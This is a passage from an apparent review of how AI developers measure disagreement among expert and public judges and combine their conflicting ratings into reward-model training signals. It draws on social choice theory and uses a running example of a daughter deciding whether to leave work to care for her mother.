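The estimated standard deviation was 1.08 for reviewers, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairings and 0.13 for writers. Some reviewers were much stricter than others, some items were harder for everyone, and certain pairs consistently accepted or rejected each other's reasoning.

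If most of the variation comes from the items, the developer should clarify the cases and instructions. If much of it comes from reviewers and pairings, the developer should record who gave each answer, because there may be no single correct label. But Chew and colleagues caution that a stable pattern doesn't prove that several answers are valid. Two people may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut, or one group may know more than another. With only four people, the estimates for reviewers and pairings are also rough.

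By contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas found that among HealthBench's physicians, the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether a reply passed a criterion, while the criterion explained 15.8%. Ignoring the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the strictest or most lenient judges would barely have reduced it.

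The remaining 81.8% of the variation is harder to interpret because it combines real differences in quality between replies, physicians' reactions to particular cases, and noise. Researchers would need the same physician to grade the same reply again to separate a settled reaction from noise. A developer who wants to explain disagreement should therefore have every judge grade at least some replies more than once.

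### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of disagreement among experts. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each.

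Three psychiatrists practised using a detailed rubric together for 90 minutes. Each then independently rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the agreement coefficients and each psychiatrist's average rating.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
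| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
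| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By common conventions, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to draw conclusions from the data. Every factor scored below both thresholds. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the overall correlation from 0.269 to 0.525, which is still only fair, and the average may not match any psychiatrist's view.

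The researchers also measured how far the psychiatrists' ratings of each reply were, on average, from the mean rating. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. They report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.566, and the least on ADHD, at 0.461. However, the figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was slightly higher than the one for suicide, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but a single result like this is modest evidence when there are ten kinds of risk to compare.

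In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent outlook. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly generous to replies that passed. B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away before they got help. C emphasised culture and circumstances, and thought an AI that knows so little about its users must state its limits. C gave a high rating for boundaries only if the reply explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

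Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed about principles, and that better calibration wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They show clearly that a developer can't assume experts will agree, but their evidence for why the psychiatrists disagreed is weaker.

Each outlook has only one representative among the three judges, so nobody can tell whether a difference in ratings comes from a school of thought or a personal habit. The psychiatrists also described their outlooks after rating the replies, and may have made their reasons sound tidier than they were. A better test would have experts state their outlooks before rating, as the paper recommends. The developer could then check whether experts who share an outlook give similar ratings. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't measure slips or noise either.

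Missing facts probably contributed too. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, with no patient history. B said that the same reply could help one patient and harm another, and that two psychiatrists might be picturing different people. The researchers could test this by adding an age, a history and a home situation to half the messages. But some disagreement would probably remain. In trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses, and according to the paper, clinicians struggle to agree even with full access to a patient's history.

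The rubric may explain some of the disagreement over boundaries. A reply earns a 4 for a "clear role statement" plus a recommendation of professional care when needed, which seems closer to C's standard than to A's. A reply earns a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A mostly gave higher ratings. The developer could split the factor into two yes-or-no criteria: whether the reply says it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help when needed. A and C might then agree on what each reply contains and be left with a much narrower difference in values, over how much a disclaimer matters.

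Alpha counts a constant gap in strictness as disagreement, and C gave almost every reply the same low rating. The negative alpha therefore need not mean, as the paper says it does, that when one psychiatrist gave a high rating, the others gave a low one. The intraclass correlation for this factor is slightly positive, so the ratings had a weak tendency to rise and fall together.

C was less strict about harm, and rated the replies as safer than the other two psychiatrists did. The paper treats C's high harm ratings as a sign that C found the replies especially dangerous, but the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. Most average harm ratings were above 4. This left little variation between replies for the psychiatrists to agree about, which may also have lowered the correlations.

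The researchers call their study an existence proof and want others to repeat it with more experts. The study gives developers good reason to measure agreement separately for each factor, and to test a clearer rubric and fuller cases before attributing any remaining disagreement to differences in values.

### Disagreement among the public

With a larger group of judges, researchers can look for patterns that three people can't reveal. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers then removed 19 people whose work looked careless, for instance because they had answered suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The other 104 people's ratings were about 60% safe,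 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Which ethnic group had the most internal agreement depended on the measure. Latino participants had the highest reliability coefficient, while White participants had the largest share of people choosing the most popular answer and multiracial participants had the smallest. A developer who reports only one measure could therefore mislead readers about which groups agree most.

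Safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The public may have missed dangers that the experts recognised. But the experts also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied rules that the public doesn't share. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences in belief from errors, poor task design and unclear conversations.

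*GRASP* (2023) tests whether a group has a shared outlook by comparing how much its members agree with each other and how much they agree with outsiders. A permutation test then shuffles the group labels among the judges many times and counts how often chance alone produces a pattern as strong. In two datasets, this revealed systematic disagreement between groups defined by more than one characteristic. A developer could use this method to check whether former carers agree more with each other about the daughter than with other judges. If they do, the test won't show whether they know more about care or value it more highly, so the developer would still need to vary the facts and forecasts.

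Groups can also help to separate careless answers from minority views. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model in which each group has its own correct answer to each item. Each judge gives their group's answer with a probability called competence, and otherwise answers by personal habit. If a former carer has a competence of 0.8 and otherwise picks one of two options at random, they will give the carers' answer 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). The model estimates every judge's competence and every group's answers together.

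In simulated data with a majority and a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of judges' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier method that assumes one correct answer for everyone. MACE tends to rate members of the minority as careless. But small groups need many more judgements. Five judgements per item were enough to recover the minority's answers with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of the judges, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%.

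Results on real data were mixed. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on unfiltered ratings or on a single label for everyone. For offensiveness, the choice of labels made no significant difference. The simulations favoured NUTMEG because they were built on its assumption that everyone in a group shares one view.

That assumption is risky for advice. If most former carers would tell the daughter to take leave and one sincerely thinks she should resign, NUTMEG treats that one answer as an error. Asking that carer to review the verdict and reasons a month later, as in VariErr, would be a fairer way to test whether the answer was a mistake. The developer could also try grouping judges by their stated outlook on family duty, which may predict their verdicts better than age or gender.

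### Predicting which cases will divide judges

If the developer could predict which cases will divide people, it could save its large panels for those cases. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of predicting disagreement. Four people had read short arguments and marked the values behind each, such as achievement or personal security. One approach predicted each person's answer and flagged an argument if the predictions differed. The other trained a model directly on whether the people had disagreed.

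Predicting disagreement directly worked far better than predicting each person's answer. With the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the direct approach had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.30 for predicting individual answers and 0.51 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were divisive with the share of divisive items the model found, and a perfect score is 1. Predicting individual answers may do badly because a mistake about any one person can create or hide a disagreement. However, the researchers gave the direct approach extra paraphrased examples, which may explain part of the gap. All four people also had a Western background.

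Predicting disagreement between physicians was much harder. Borgohain and Mariathas first tried simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, and then a numerical summary of the whole text's meaning. The model using simple features ranked a randomly chosen divisive case above a randomly chosen undisputed one 58% of the time. The model using the summary of meaning did so 48.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

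Of the few warning signs that emerged, the most useful for someone choosing cases is the one already mentioned, missing context or ambiguous wording. Physicians also tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and to split over borderline ones, but the researchers measured quality from the physicians' own ratings, which automatically produces part of this pattern. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, for criteria about whether a reply should seek more context. Judges may well disagree in the same way about whether an adviser should answer the daughter's short message or first ask about her brother and her savings.

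Disagreement also depends on which model writes the replies. On boundaries, the three psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5's replies, with an average deviation of 0.92, and on empathy they disagreed most about Grok-4's. A developer who measures agreement on one model's replies should therefore measure it again when the model changes.

Reward models can help identify disagreement if they predict a spread of ratings instead of one number. In *Diverging Preferences*, these models were better than standard ones at telling which pairs of replies divided people. They scored 0.16 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

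The developer could begin by giving a few hundred varied cases to several judges each, then train a model to predict directly how much judges will disagree. The developer would then send twenty judges any new cases where the model predicts strong disagreement or important facts are missing. They should also receive a random sample of the other cases, as they should when cases are selected by a model's uncertainty. A model trained on arguments about jobs and parents might not recognise what divides people when a daughter asks whether to tell her mother the diagnosis.

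## Combining disagreeing judgements into one training signal

After the developer has corrected the slips and filled in the missing facts, the twenty judges will probably still disagree about what the daughter should do. Ordinary training needs one target for each case, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the judgements. Different rules can produce different advice from the same judgements, and each rule depends on an assumption about why people disagree.

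### Majority vote and mean ratings

Majority vote assumes that a question has a right answer, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and that judges make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, if five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. Majority vote is therefore a good way to settle factual questions, such as whether a reply mentions unpaid leave. When judges disagree about values, the vote shows only which side is larger, so an 11–9 split produces the same label as a unanimous verdict. Kohli (2026) points out in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that training on such labels makes models overconfident about ambiguous items.

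With more than two options, the winner may not have a majority. Suppose eight judges tell the daughter to keep working, seven tell her to take leave and five tell her to resign. "Keep working" wins with 40% of the votes, although 60% of the judges want her to stop working for at least a while.

Mean ratings reflect how strongly judges feel. Suppose twelve judges rate "keep working" 70 out of 100 and "take leave" 60, while the other eight rate them 10 and 90. "Take leave" has the higher mean, 72 to 46, although most judges slightly prefer "keep working". That result is reasonable if the eight really care more, but they may just use the ends of the scale more freely, or exaggerate to get their way. The developer could rescale each judge's ratings to the same average and spread, but this would remove real differences in strength of feeling along with differences in how judges use the scale.

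An average can also hide the thinking behind the ratings, which is why Jafari and colleagues call averages of their psychiatrists' ratings "arithmetic compromises".

### Weighting judges by their reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that gives more weight to accurate judges without needing an answer key. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, usually from the majority, and then alternates between two steps:

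1. **Estimate the judges.** For each judge, calculate how often they say yes when the answer is probably yes, and how often they say no when it is probably no.
2. **Estimate the answers.** For each case, calculate how probable each answer is, given the verdicts and the judges' estimated error rates:

P(yes | verdicts) ∝ P(yes) × Π P(judge j's verdict | yes)

The calculation for "no" has the same form, and the two results are scaled to add up to 1. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. *DAiSEE* (2016) used this method to label video clips for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration.

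The algorithm works well when a right answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated data with known answers and twelve labellers, two of whom were usually wrong. With five labels per item, it recovered 94.4% of the answers, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. With mediocre labellers in place of the two bad ones, its lead shrank to 3–3.5 percentage points. *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020) used the algorithm to decide which sentences in forum posts contain advice, and found it preferable to majority vote. Whether a sentence contains advice is close to a factual question, but whether the advice is good often isn't.

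The algorithm cannot independently check which judges are right. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual quality score for a judge, which is the estimated chance that they give the true answer, averaged over the possible answers. But those "true" answers come from the same judges' verdicts, so a judge who often disagrees with the rest will get a low score.

Suppose ten judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases about giving up work to care for a parent. Seven usually put the adult child's independence first, and three put the parent's needs first. The two groups agree on 60 cases. On the other 40, the seven outvote the three, so the algorithm starts by treating the seven as correct. Allowing for a few mistakes, it might estimate that each of the seven is right 95% of the time and each of the three 60%.

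In a simple version with one error rate per judge and both answers treated as equally likely at the start, a judge who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.94 for each of the seven and 0.41 for each of the three. Suppose only five of the judges see the daughter's case. The three in the minority tell her to resign, and two from the majority tell her not to. The weights total 1.22 for resigning and 5.89 against, so the algorithm gives a 99% probability that she shouldn't resign, even though three of the five judges said she should. Those three may have read every case carefully, but their judgements count for less because they consistently held a less common view.

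Kohli found signs of this problem in real data, using the chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues had asked people to rate as safe or unsafe. In the set of 350 conversations, the algorithm was over 99% confident of its answer for 98% of them, although people had often disagreed. Across this set and a larger one, it estimated that people recognised a truly safe conversation 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. With ten ratings per conversation, its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.23 with how much the full group disagreed, compared with 0.63 for a simple count of the ratings. Kohli acknowledges that using the full group's split as the standard favours simple counts. The results show that the algorithm discards disagreement, but can't establish whether that disagreement was worth keeping.

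*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to 42,501 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. Language models, rather than people, scored how acceptable each person's conduct was from 0 to 1. The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden "true" verdict, but the researchers say they are seeking coherence, not correctness, because such dilemmas rarely have an objective answer. Even so, if a model systematically departs from the consensus, they assume it has probably misunderstood a moral theory and retrain it to agree more. A developer who did the same to human judges would be correcting people for having an unusual outlook.

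Reliability weights are still useful for the factual parts of a case, such as whether a reply gets the daughter's savings right. For the parts that depend on values, the developer should read a low-scoring judge's rationales before deciding whether to discount that judge's verdicts.

### What an ordinary reward model does with mixed opinions

A developer can skip all these rules and fit a reward model directly to everyone's comparisons, but the training procedure contains a rule of its own. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when context such as who made each comparison is hidden from the model, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three options, each judge's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets 0.

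Suppose 60% of judges think the daughter should keep working, with taking leave as their second choice and resigning as their third. The other 40% prefer taking leave, then resigning, then keeping working.

| | A: keep working | B: take leave | C: resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60% who rank A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from the 40% who rank B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average points (Borda score) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
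| Best-fitting reward, with C set to 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Judges prefer continuing to work over each alternative by 60 to 40, but the reward model gives a higher score to taking leave. Its scores imply that about 58% of judges would choose leave over continuing to work, when only 40% would.

The reason is that one score per option can't reproduce all three results. The best fit instead matches each option's total. For every option a, the scores satisfy

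Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the rivals b. The right-hand side is the option's Borda score, and the left-hand side rises with r_a, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small lead into near-certainty. In theory, it multiplies the adviser's initial probability of giving each reply by exp(β × reward), where a larger β means harder training. If the adviser starts equally likely to recommend each option and β is 10, it learns to recommend leave about 95% of the time.

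#### Small choices that change the result

Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that many developers replace the judgements on each pair of replies with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Option A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the adviser would reverse its earlier advice and learn to recommend that the daughter keep working.

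The result also depends on which replies the judges see. Without the reply telling the daughter to resign, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Every judge prefers leave to resigning, so including that reply adds comparisons that leave always wins, which raises its score.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the set contains four slightly reworded versions of "keep working", and judges divide evenly between them, each version scores 2.7 and "leave" scores 2.6. A wins again, although no judge has changed their mind. This matters because language models tend to produce similar replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. This avoids having to remove every duplicate, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

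### When the compromise is a virtue

Borda count favours options that are widely acceptable. In the example, 40% of judges rank carrying on as before as the worst option for the daughter, while nobody ranks leave last. A rule that followed the majority would ignore how strongly the minority objected. If an adviser has to give everyone in her position the same recommendation, leave is a sensible choice. It also lets her return to her job if she finds the other 60% were right.

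But a reply can be widely acceptable because it is vague. The daughter would learn little from "Find a balance between your mother's needs and your own", but it offends nobody and could easily outscore two clear replies that each have supporters and opponents. A compromise, such as halving her hours, can also fail where either alternative would have worked.

Borda count also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students with low incomes, but the poorer students badly need this information. Suppose mentioning the grant leaves the 80% of users who don't need it worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average gain is 3.2 points,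 but the reward model learns to leave the grant out because most people prefer replies without it.

Averaging people's ratings would give the right answer in this case if they rated honestly and on comparable scales. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous if it let the people with the most extreme views determine the result.

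An ordinary reward model ranks options by average benefit if the hidden influences are random noise that affects every option in the same way. So the method is reasonable when judges are merely inconsistent, but least reliable when they disagree for systematic reasons.

Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. If the 60% who want the daughter to keep working falsely rank leave last, below resigning, the scores become 1.2 for keeping the job, 1.0 for resigning and 0.8 for leave, so their favourite wins. Paid judges may have little reason to do this, but campaigners who volunteer to shape a widely used adviser might do it. Keeping rankings private and asking judges for written reasons makes misreporting harder.

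### Majorities that contradict themselves

So far the developer has combined only verdicts. Combining the reasons as well creates a new difficulty, because simple ways of combining judgements can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, citing a 2002 paper by List and Pettit. Philosophers call the best-known example of this inconsistency the discursive dilemma.

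Suppose three judges agree that the daughter should resign if and only if two things are true: her mother won't be safe unless the daughter moves nearby, and a daughter should put a parent's safety before her own career.

| | Mother unsafe without her? | Safety before career? | Should she resign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
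| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the three judges answered the first two questions at random, this would happen in 6 of the 64 combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. Real answers aren't random, so the actual rate could be higher or lower.

A developer who takes the most common reasons and the most common verdict separately would therefore train the adviser to tell the daughter, "Your mother isn't safe without you, and her safety matters more than your job, so you shouldn't resign." Similarly, if each line of a rubric comes from a separate majority, a reply may have to contradict itself to get full marks. CoVal's shorter rubrics reduce this risk because their criteria have to be compatible.

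One solution is to keep each judge's rationale attached to that judge's verdict. The adviser then trains on three coherent arguments, two against resigning and one in favour, instead of a contradictory mixture. If the developer needs a single answer, it can hold a vote on the premises and derive the verdict from them, or hold a vote on the verdict and use reasons only from judges who reached the winning verdict.

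Voting on the premises lets different people settle different questions. Dementia nurses could answer the first, and a cross-section of the public could answer the second. But in this example it produces the verdict that the daughter should resign, which two of the three judges think is wrong. It also works only if the judges accept the same rule for getting from premises to verdict. Judge 2 might think the brother's help changes the verdict, but neither question covers it. Voting on the verdict is safer when the developer can't be sure it has identified all the premises.

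### Looking for a fairer rule

Economists, philosophers and mathematicians have studied these problems for decades in a field called social choice theory. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use this work to decide whom to ask, what to ask for and how to combine the answers. In their example, 23 people rank three options, which could be the daughter's. Four people rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A.

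| Rule | How it works | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2, 1 or 0 points for each ranking | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Follows the majorities, dropping the narrowest where they conflict | B, C, A |

Each rule produces a different winner from the same 23 rankings. The majority preferences also form a cycle, with A beating B by 12 to 11, B beating C by 13 to 10, and C beating A by 15 to 8.

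In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The rule must produce a consistent order from any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, order any two options only by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. Better mathematics can't remove this conflict, so whoever designs a rule must choose which condition to relax. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual choice is to let other options affect how a pair is ranked. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

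#### Respecting unanimous preferences

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the model to score reply A above reply B if every judge prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is achievable.

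They studied linear reward models, in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both requirements. This happens because the model can't adjust each reply's score separately. Changing the weight on warmth, for instance, changes the score of every warm reply. The best overall fit may therefore misrank a pair of replies even if all twenty judges agreed on which was better.

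Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both requirements, based on Copeland's rule but modified so that it never ranks a pair against a unanimous preference. Real reward models are usually more flexible than linear ones, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the downsides of imposing the requirements anyway.

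None of this shows how often deployed reward models contradict a unanimous preference. A developer can measure this for its own model by leaving some pairs on which every judge agreed out of training, then checking how often the model's ranking differs from the judges'.

#### How much benefit a rule can lose

Another way to compare rules is by how badly they can serve people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any adviser could provide to the average benefit the trained adviser provides. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people could get only half the average benefit the best adviser would provide.

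In their model, each person would get a benefit u between 0 and 1 from each reply, and prefers reply x to reply y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). Here β measures how reliably people choose the reply that benefits them more. If each person compares only one pair, then for every method of training there is some population for which the distortion is at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

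This holds however many people take part. When β is 5, someone who would get the full benefit from one reply and none from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The bound is still 2.53, so in the worst case the best method delivers only about 39% of the possible benefit. This is because a single comparison gives little information about how much someone cares.

An ordinary reward model does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about β when β is large, roughly twice the unavoidable amount. Training usually also penalises the adviser for straying from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

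Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee for large β, with or without the penalty. The method looks for a way of answering that no other would beat in a majority vote, on average, rather than giving each reply a score. If one option beats every rival, the method always recommends that option. If the majorities form a cycle, it chooses among the options at random. For the 23 rankings above, it would choose A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%.

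This is a strong theoretical result, but it is not obviously a reason to use the method to advise the daughter. In the earlier example, where 60% of judges wanted her to keep working, Nash learning would always tell her to do so, and the minority's objections would have no effect. When the majorities form a cycle, her advice would depend on chance. The guarantee also covers the worst possible population, and real ones may be much easier to serve. It concerns how much people benefit from replies by their own standards, which may differ from how wise the advice is.

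The theory suggests an easy practical step, which is to ask each judge for more than one comparison and record who made them. With only one comparison from each judge, a developer can't tell whether the judges are indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of outlooks, under fairly mild assumptions. A developer could then choose a rule that protects people who would lose badly. For example, a reply worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits together ranks the first reply higher.

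### The moral graph

Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit organisation, think that voting and averaging are the wrong way to combine values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that people's values improve as they learn, so a rule that finds the average or most popular value discards what the most thoughtful people have learned. They propose a moral graph, which is a network of values joined by links that show which value people consider wiser in a particular context. It takes four steps to build:

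1. A chatbot asks a participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult message. If the participant gives a slogan or rule, the chatbot asks what it protects, or when they have lived by it.
2. The chatbot writes a values card, which lists what the person pays attention to when choosing well. For the daughter's question, a card might list decisions that the mother can still make for herself and signs that the daughter is acting out of guilt.
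3. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Other participants say whether the person in each story became wiser, and a link forms if most of them agree.
4. An algorithm called PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, ranks the values for each context.

PageRank gives a value more credit if it improves on values that are themselves highly rated:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/links(u)

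Here N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u that people judged less wise than v, links(u) is the number of links leading out of u, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose people judge "being there for her" wiser than "doing my duty", and "helping her live as she chooses" wiser than "being there for her". "Being there for her" and "helping her live as she chooses" each have one incoming link. After scaling, PageRank gives "helping her live as she chooses" 47% of the total, "being there for her" 34% and "doing my duty" 18%, because each value passes part of its score to the one judged wiser.

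#### The American trial

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three messages, which were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and what weapons rioters had used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 links.

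In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked the wisest. The institute's first report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, found that Republicans and Democrats often agreed on which values were wiser, despite their different views on abortion. On the parenting question, people broadly agreed that awakening a child's curiosity was wiser than imposing discipline. Of the 71 possible links with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction.

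The ranking sometimes placed values drawn from relevant experience higher without anyone having to define who counted as an expert. One value, "informed autonomy", came from a woman who had considered having an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to learn from former carers without deciding in advance how much weight to give their views, but it is a single example.

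#### Objections

The high level of agreement may be due largely to the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. A developer could test the stories' influence by showing half the participants an equally persuasive story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most people approve of both changes, the link shows little about which value is wiser.

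PageRank also assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one link to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this over one step, but say it needs more research. They also found that participants approved of values from other people's scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). They treat this as evidence that the values apply widely, but the values may instead be so general that they would suit almost any situation.

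The online forum comment *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al* raises a more basic worry, that people may have the wrong values and be unable to recognise it. The graph could then record a shared mistake as wisdom. This objection applies to every rule in this section, but it is especially awkward for one that is meant to find the wisest values. Critics can at least use the graph to see which links they disagree with and who supported them.

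The trial didn't test whether the method improves advice either. *OpenAI x DFT* acknowledges that participants judged the process without having used a model trained on its results, and that their satisfaction might fall once they had. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a later $5,550 grant to generate training data and fine-tune an openly available model.

In the daughter's case, the main limitation is that agreement about values may not settle what she should do. Judges could all agree that it is wise to help her mother live as she chooses, yet disagree about whether the daughter must resign to do so. If they disagree about which of two values is wiser, the method leaves out the link between them and lets the model use its own discretion. This avoids inventing a consensus, but it leaves the adviser without human guidance where the judges were most divided. The developer could use the graph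 to decide which considerations a reply should raise, and keep the judges' conflicting verdicts as separate data.

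## Training a model to represent several judgements

A developer who wants to preserve the judges' disagreement has to train the model on their conflicting verdicts without first choosing between them. Training methods differ mainly in how much they record about who gave each answer, which limits how the finished adviser can use the disagreement.

### Soft labels

Suppose ten judges say whether the daughter should stop working for a while, and seven say yes. Majority vote turns this into the label "yes". A soft label keeps the share, 0.7, as the training target. The model reads the case and outputs a probability q that a judge would say yes, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a loss called cross-entropy:

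loss = −[0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. It rises to 1.39 when q is 0.99, because three judges said no and the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.01. With the majority label, the loss would be −ln q, which is 0.36 when q is 0.7 and 0.01 when q is 0.99. Majority labels therefore train the model to be certain about a question on which the judges disagreed.

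Soft labels are easy to collect, since each judge only has to answer once and the developer doesn't have to record who they are. But training on them doesn't improve every prediction. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect say whether each comment was sexist. Soft labels largely preserved the models' overall accuracy. They brought predictions closer to the human split on comments that divided the annotators, but made predictions worse on unanimous comments. Neither these models nor models that predicted each annotator separately could reliably identify which comments were contested.

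One possible explanation is that the models learned to hedge about everything. The targets were also crude, because three annotators can produce only four different shares. An adviser that learned to hedge in the same way might sound unsure whether the daughter can lock her mother in the house, so a developer should check unanimous and contested cases separately.

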